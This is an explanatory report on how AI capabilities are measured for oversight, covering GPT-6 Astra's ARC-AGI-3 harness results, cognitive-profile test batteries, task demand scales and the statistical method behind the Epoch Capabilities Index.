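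ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model must choose what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory tools, which for Astra are again retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published both sets of results on 3 September, with the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

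| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The worst result with the Provider Adapter is 34 percentage points higher than the best one with the Standard harness. Remembering the game evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move. Each run cost roughly $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 to $23,000 with the Provider Adapter. The best Standard run cost about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

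ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The like-for-like comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. The Standard scores are not perfectly matched either, because ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8 per cent at that setting.

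An overseer who wants to know the most a system can do has reason to prefer the second figure. The adapter relies on features that any developer using OpenAI's service can switch on, so 99.9 per cent is closer to what customers can get from Astra. If the same memory tools help as much with a long attack on a computer network, a test without them would seriously understate the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol gives overseers reason to be cautious about low scores on the official test, because it scored 7.8 per cent when, according to OpenAI, it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

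A better score is harder to interpret when it comes from a specially built harness. In the foundation's early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and their knowledge of those games probably accounted for much of the success. An attacker could give a model the same kind of help, but only on a task the attacker already understood well. The general memory tools in the Provider Adapter contain no such knowledge, so Astra's result with them is better evidence of the model's own ability.

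### Whether Astra is general intelligence

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. It also quoted Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to TNW, OpenAI cited the score in declaring that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun.

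Kamradt's statement is based on the Provider Adapter runs. At max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even after the systems learned to win.

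ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at the test's launch that saturating the test would not prove general intelligence, and Mike Knoop, Chollet's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails at games people find easy would fall short of this definition, but winning them shows only that it can learn one kind of task. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and actions with predictable effects, and much human work has none of these features. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, makes the broader criticism that the ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle.

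OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the games provide little evidence about that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Other evidence at the launch suggested uneven progress. TNW reported that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, though the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks soon afterwards.

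ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

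## Test batteries modelled on human cognition

The ARC-AGI puzzles test reasoning, one of many abilities that psychologists measure in people. An intelligence test may also cover vocabulary, memory for lists and speed at simple tasks, because a person can be strong in one and weak in another. Several research groups now propose testing AI systems in a similar way. This produces a capability profile, a set of scores for different abilities, which an evaluator can combine into one number or report separately.

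The best-known classification of human cognitive abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who know many words also tend to understand difficult passages, so a factor analyst would infer a common ability behind both. More than a century of such studies led to a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one now follow the theory to some degree, though psychologists still dispute parts of it.

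### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten, each worth 10 points, so a system with 100 points would be AGI. The table gives an example task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

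| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
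| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 58 points. Each ability's 10 points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points and planning 1. Retrieval includes 4 points for not making things up, which an evaluator might check by asking about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened. Neither model earned any of those 4 points.

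Hendrycks and colleagues describe the framework's tasks and give examples, but they do not set a fixed list of questions. An evaluator grades a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for and slower to go out of date than an ordinary benchmark score, but two careful graders could reach different totals for the same system.

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 10 of those points come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment. Those 10 points help measure how closely GPT-5 resembles a person, but they would matter much less to an overseer mainly concerned about attacks on computer networks carried out through typed commands.

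The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. To earn points, a system has to retain new information, such as an address from earlier in the day, the plot of a film it saw last weekend or a formatting rule colleagues agreed this week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this lack to amnesia, because the system must relearn its situation in every interaction. Developers partly make up for it by enlarging the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

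An overseer should still count effective workarounds when judging a system's capability. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, memory tools greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score without any change to the model. This does not refute the prediction, because a game is much shorter than a project lasting several weeks. But it shows that a score of zero for an ability can overstate how limited a system is in practice.

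Nobody seems to have kept the scores up to date. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had no scores for the models overseers were dealing with by then.

### Two systems with the same average

Two systems can have the same AGI score of 60 but need different oversight. One might score 60 per cent on all ten abilities, while the other scores 100 per cent on six of them and zero on long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed.

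The even system is not reliable in any area, so its users need to check all of its work. The uneven system could do written work within a single session with lighter checking, provided its operator kept it away from tasks that depend on images, quick reactions or memory of earlier sessions. Its potential for misuse is also more worrying, because a person attacking a network could read the screen and keep the notes themselves, and would need the system only for knowledge and reasoning. An overseer should therefore give priority to testing the uneven system for dangerous capabilities in knowledge and reasoning, and test it again whenever it is connected to a memory tool or an image reader, because either could remove a weakness at once.

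An ordinary average hides this difference because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, allows this much less. It gives the even system 60 and the uneven one zero. If the uneven system scored 10 per cent instead of zero on its four weak abilities, its ordinary average would rise to 64, but its geometric mean would be only about 40. The geometric mean is a better guide to a job that needs all ten abilities. Neither mean helps much in assessing misuse, because the overseer needs to know about the particular abilities that the harm requires and the user lacks.

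Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired, and recommend that evaluators publish the score for each ability along with the total. They also distinguish AGI from "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI", which could engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure and might arrive earlier. A total well below 100 is therefore no evidence that a system is safe. A high total isn't direct evidence of danger either, because full marks for an ability show only that the system matches a highly proficient adult, and designing a pathogen takes a specialist.

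### Comparing systems with people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues present a framework from Google DeepMind. They object that earlier proposals, including the AGI score, cover only part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues' list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor its own thinking, and executive functions include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but want evaluators to record it for every faculty.

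In this framework, evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be hidden from developers, varied in format and difficulty, and checked by an independent party. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and the ten percentages form its profile.

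Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile falls below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would, they say, match at least half of the people in the sample. This is a hard standard, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must still be less than half unless the same people are above the median in every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

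So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile real systems. They find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and note that many of the better benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them.

Burnell and colleagues also leave open the difficult question of when to allow tools. They want to test a system together with its built-in tools, since people will use it that way. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest deciding test by test whether to allow tools, and giving the human participants the same ones. They add that a profile does not measure a system's propensities, and that anyone deploying a system for a particular job must still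 test it on that job.

To fill the gaps, Google launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited entrants to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Half of the $200,000 in prizes was for the two best entries in each of the five categories, and half was for the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April, and Google promised results on 1 June. Entrants were asked for tests, so even a winning entry would need a human baseline before it could be used to place a system on DeepMind's scale.

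The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a simpler profile for policymakers in June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators describe the state of AI as a whole on nine scales, which include language, creativity, social interaction and, unlike the AGI score, handling physical objects. Each scale has five levels described in words, and level 5 is equivalent to full human ability. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Levels this broad suit decisions about schools or worker training, which take years to have an effect. They are too coarse for choosing one model's safeguards, because that model and its much stronger successor could both be at level 3.

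### Rating the tasks

A human percentile depends on which people took the test, and an average score depends on which questions were in it. Burden proposed avoiding the dependence on questions by reporting the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Burden co-wrote, extended this idea from mazes to almost any question a language model can answer in text.

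Eighteen scales measure what a question demands. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge such as natural science. Another measures how unusual the question is, and so how unlikely a model is to have memorised it. The last measures how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it when she returns. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

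The language model GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of the questions and agree on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The ratings show that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service examination questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain only easy questions, so they would not distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

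A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability, and fit a curve to the success rate at each level. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would bring this figure below 40 per cent, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. Other models' results do not affect the score either, though they do affect a statistical index that estimates many models' abilities together.

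A 50% success rate is an arbitrary cut-off, and an overseer may need a different one. An attacker may need to succeed only occasionally at much harder levels, while a hospital would want to use a system only at levels well below the one where it succeeds half the time.

In profiles of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this last ability.

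### Predicting success on new tasks

The ratings can also help predict failures. Suppose a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too weak. For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each AI system. Each model estimates the system's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and the difficulty of guessing the answer.

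The 2025 preprint scored its forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecast favours a randomly chosen question the system got right over a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The preprint's forecast probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.01 for familiar tasks and 0.04 for new benchmarks.

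An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one task the system gets right and one it gets wrong, the forecast ranks them in the wrong order one time in four. This is accurate enough for deciding which tasks to test first, but not for letting a system work unchecked wherever the forecast is favourable. On new benchmarks, accuracy also fell further for models that reason at length, a group that includes the strongest systems of 2026, than for other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands they covered. They expect better data to restore the accuracy, but have not yet shown that it does. Their results also come from questions with answers that a program can grade, and provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

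*Scales++*, by a different team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), used 16 of the scales to choose a small, varied sample of questions from a benchmark. The team could estimate a model's full score on a collection of six benchmarks, with an average error of 3.2 per cent, after testing it on only 0.25 per cent of the questions. This supports the claim that the ratings reflect real properties of the questions, though an overall score is easier to predict than success on a particular question.

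Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the approach to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They wrote 18 scales of their own for capabilities that most workers share, and used them to profile six AI systems on 19,535 benchmark questions. They then asked 410 employees in six kinds of work to choose their five most important activities. For each activity, the employees picked the five capabilities it needed most and divided 100 points among them.

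A system's suitability for an activity combines its capability levels, *θ*, with the employees' weights, *w*, which add up to 1:

S = (Σ *w* *θ*ᵖ)^(1/p)

If *p* is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as *p* falls further, the weakest capability matters more. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean, so a system that is very weak in a capability the activity needs scores low even if it is excellent at everything else.

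Unlike the forecasts of Zhou and colleagues, this score is not a probability of success, because the employees rated how important a capability was and not how much of it their work required. An activity might depend heavily on memory but involve remembering only two or three things, which a mediocre system could manage. Prunty and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores to choose what to try out, and still expect employers to run a pilot. They found that the systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, and that different workplace activities drew on much the same core capabilities. An employer may therefore learn more by finding out what current systems are generally bad at than by comparing suppliers.

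### Using human tests on machines

Psychologists validated their tests on people, and a test may measure something else in a machine. An adult who can discuss contract law can almost certainly recognise a kettle and remember this morning, so an intelligence test doesn't need to check those abilities. Prunty and colleagues argue that AI systems have no such common foundation, and a test that assumes one may miss a basic weakness. Psychological tests also tend to be short and widely published, so a model that passes the Sally-Anne false-belief test may be matching a pattern from its training data without working out what Sally believes.

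Both proposals for human-style batteries include precautions against memorised answers. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to reword questions or use similar new ones, and Burnell and colleagues insist on hidden tasks in several formats. These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that a faculty means the same thing in a machine as in a person. A short memory test is informative about a person because psychologists know what else people with that score can usually do. Burnell and colleagues reply that they measure what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Until researchers do, a low attention score, for example, gives an overseer little idea of which tasks will go wrong.

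This objection is weaker against demand scales because researchers have tested whether the ratings predict success. However, these tests support the ratings as a group more than each individual scale. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predict almost as well as the full set. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their 18 capabilities because the two language models doing the rating disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one usually demanded others too. A profile with 18 separate numbers can therefore look more precise than the evidence allows.

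Language models rate the questions that test language models, which may also seem circular. Prunty and colleagues answer that the rater only applies rules written by human experts, and that these ratings agree well with people's. This answer is reasonable as long as people can judge the questions themselves, which will be harder at the levels where the best systems now work.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities in the AGI score equally to reward breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. The choice matters a great deal when a system's abilities are uneven. GPT-5 averages 90 per cent for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 35 per cent for the other six abilities. Deciding what counts as a separate ability is also a kind of weighting. Mathematics, for instance, makes up a tenth of the AGI score but has no separate entry in DeepMind's list.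 Publishing the profile lets readers choose their own weights, but anyone who writes a rule based on it has to settle on some. A regulator could avoid a total by setting a limit for each ability relevant to a given harm, but would then have to justify each limit.

Human norms also leave out abilities that people do not have. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images, and they expect to add such abilities to later versions. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude superhuman performance because they want to define human-level AI. That is legitimate for a definition, but it makes the score less useful for oversight as systems improve. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a successor that solved problems no mathematician could solve would score no higher in that subject. DeepMind's percentiles have the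 same limit once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

Researchers can always extend a demand scale to level 6 or 7, but they also need questions at those levels. The best models that Zhou and colleagues tested still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so the fitted curves placed some of these models' abilities above 5, where there were no questions to check the estimates. These estimates also depend on the assumption that every model would fail completely at level 20. The later workplace battery is even easier. After Prunty and colleagues merged the capabilities, no question reached level 5 on any capability, and few reached level 4.

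## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become saturated within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Models released several years apart have therefore rarely taken the same tests, and a shared test often fails to distinguish them. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

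The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale wide enough to include both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview*, which lists 41 component benchmarks, describes the index itself as an independent product that Epoch fully controls.

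### Linking the benchmarks

The method resembles item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. Researchers in educational testing developed the theory to compare students who had sat different exams, but the exams must share some test-takers. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an old benchmark, a new model scores 88 per cent on a new one, and neither has been run on the other's benchmark. If a third model scores 88 per cent on the old benchmark and 50 per cent on the new one, it is evidently stronger than the old model and weaker than the new one.

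To work out how much stronger, Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is a model's expected score on a benchmark, as a share of full marks, and *e* is the constant of about 2.718. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard than when it mixes easy and hard tasks.

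If both slopes in the example are 1, a score of 88 per cent puts a model 2 units above a benchmark. The third model is then 2 units above the old model, and the new model is 2 units above the third. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they have no test in common.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not force newer models to rank higher.

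Item response theory normally uses the answer to each question. Ho and colleagues instead used a model's average score on each benchmark, because many benchmarks publish nothing more detailed. They acknowledge that this makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice as much.

### Anchoring the scale

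The scores determine only relative positions. If we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A different choice of zero would change the percentage difference between these scores, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

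### Why hard benchmarks matter

For example, a model with a capability of 2 on the paper's scale, close to that of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might take two benchmarks that both have a slope of 1.5. The harder one has a difficulty of 1, so the exponent is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5 and the expected score is about 82 per cent. The easier one has a difficulty of −2, so the exponent is −6 and the expected score is about 99.8 per cent.

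If the model's capability rose by 0.1, its expected score would rise by about 2.1 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 0.03 on the easier one. Random variation in scores also shrinks near 100 per cent, which partly offsets the easier benchmark's smaller response. Statisticians account for both effects by measuring the information in a score as *α*²p(1 − p), where *α* is the benchmark's slope and p is the expected score. The slopes are equal here, and p(1 − p) is about 0.149 for the harder benchmark and 0.0025 for the easier one, so the harder benchmark is about 60 times as informative. An estimate based on the easier benchmark alone would have a margin of error nearly eight times as wide as one based on the harder benchmark alone.

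Scores near zero are just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

The slope also affects how long a benchmark stays useful. On the public scale, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145. But a model at 169 should score about 99 per cent on ARC-AGI and 87 per cent on WeirdML, so WeirdML would be more informative about models at that level if the two tests are equally noisy. When hard benchmarks run out, the scores overseers most need to know, those of the strongest models, become the least certain.

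### The Bayesian revision

On 4 November 2026, Epoch researchers Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a new way of calculating the index. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new method provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch compare models directly.

The original method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. The new one is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possible values and uses the scores to work out how plausible each is. The initial range for capability and difficulty is very wide, so the scores largely determine the estimates. The computer then draws thousands of complete sets of values, in which more plausible values appear more often. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a model's index as the average of its capability over these sets, and reports the interval that contains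 the middle 90 per cent. The probability that one model is more capable than another can be estimated as the share of sets in which its capability is higher.

The revision also treats noise more realistically. The old method gave a 5-point error the same weight whether the expected score was 50 or 95 per cent. The new method assumes a standard deviation of

2*σ*√(p(1 − p))

where *σ* is the benchmark's own noise at an expected score of 50 per cent. For the easy benchmark in the example above, scores should vary only about a tenth as much as they would at the midpoint. Because *σ* differs between benchmarks, an erratic benchmark has less influence than a consistent one.

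Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as guessing. Ho and colleagues had required scores on four benchmarks, whatever the scores were. The stricter rule excludes models with too little informative data, but a model that scored above 90 per cent on everything would also have no index until someone tested it on harder tasks.

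The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty in the new version because Epoch sets their values at 130 and 150. The interval for every other model describes its position relative to these two. The new version still assumes that capability is a single number and that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. The intervals do not account for the chance that either assumption is wrong.

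### The trend since GPT-4

Epoch gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results for other models can change a model's score even if nobody has tested it again. Astra's increase from 167 to 169 therefore doesn't mean that the model improved.

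On 17 November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when it tried them on tasks from its own work. In an earlier round with 11 such tasks, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing an informative experiment or interpreting the results.

The frontier rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra's September score. Epoch AI dates the faster pace to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

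Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace without specifying when it should occur. They found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier advanced 1.95 times as fast. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their detector also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data that had none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

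Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

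WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

Epoch AI adds that the three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Models are therefore easy to train in these areas by rewarding correct answers, and developers have targeted them. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check, such as judging a legal argument. An overseer should therefore be careful about applying the faster trend to a danger that depends on other skills.

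### Evidence for a common factor

A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on a benchmark in one category is quite a good guide to its rank in another.

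Ho and colleagues also checked how well one capability number per model reproduced the scores. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. This check is lenient because they had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities. They then compared the capabilities with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on some models and checked it on others. The capabilities accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for 18 individual benchmarks.

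Some of this agreement probably arises because the data span several generations of models. Developers have trained each generation with more computing power and better methods, so newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. That would produce high correlations even if different skills could vary independently. Correlations among the leading models of a single month may well be lower, and overseers often have to compare such models.

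In *General capability*, an essay on attempts to measure AI progress, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that a common factor also depends on who takes the tests. Because people resemble one another, as do language models, researchers can find a reasonably good single scale for each group. He would expect the common factor to be much weaker if people took the AI benchmarks or models took human intelligence tests.

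### Differences the index hides

Ho and colleagues found systematic errors in their predictions. Several Claude models did better than expected on a software engineering benchmark and worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This suggests Anthropic and Google have trained their models for different strengths.

They also cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that as few as two factors could account for most of the differences in scores. The first was roughly general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, as Claude models often did. Burnham used nearly the same data as Ho and colleagues, so the second factor was present in the benchmarks behind the index, but a single number leaves it out.

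The score also depends on which benchmarks are counted. As Lewis understands it, Epoch leaves out tests that need vision when it scores a model that cannot process images, so the missing ability does not lower the model's score. Hendrycks and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 zero for visual processing in their AGI score. If a model that cannot process images were meant to control a robot, leaving out the vision tests would overstate its capability.

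Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low index despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with an index of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect of a model with a general index of 160. The separate indices provide some of the detail that the general index leaves out, but they do not cover areas such as biology.

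### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Lewis accepts that a single scale puts models in roughly the right order, but objects to treating the distances along it as real. A scale has equal intervals if one more unit always represents the same increase, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Epoch AI claims that the index has this property, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Lewis argues that without equal intervals, we can say that one model is more capable than another, but not that progress has sped up.

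Lewis thinks the intervals come from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit, and going from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. A different curve would give different intervals, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve in a comparison by Ho and colleagues. He considers this a minor problem, because reasonable alternatives would change the intervals between neighbouring models but leave the broad picture much the same.

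Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark designers aim for tasks that separate current models from the next ones. If progress were slowing down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the one before, a small improvement would produce a large rise in scores, and progress could appear steady. The index can correct for this through the slopes, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. On every benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent would have to represent about the same gain in ability as a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. Lewis doubts that the curves share a shape, and if they don't, the data would establish only the order of the models.

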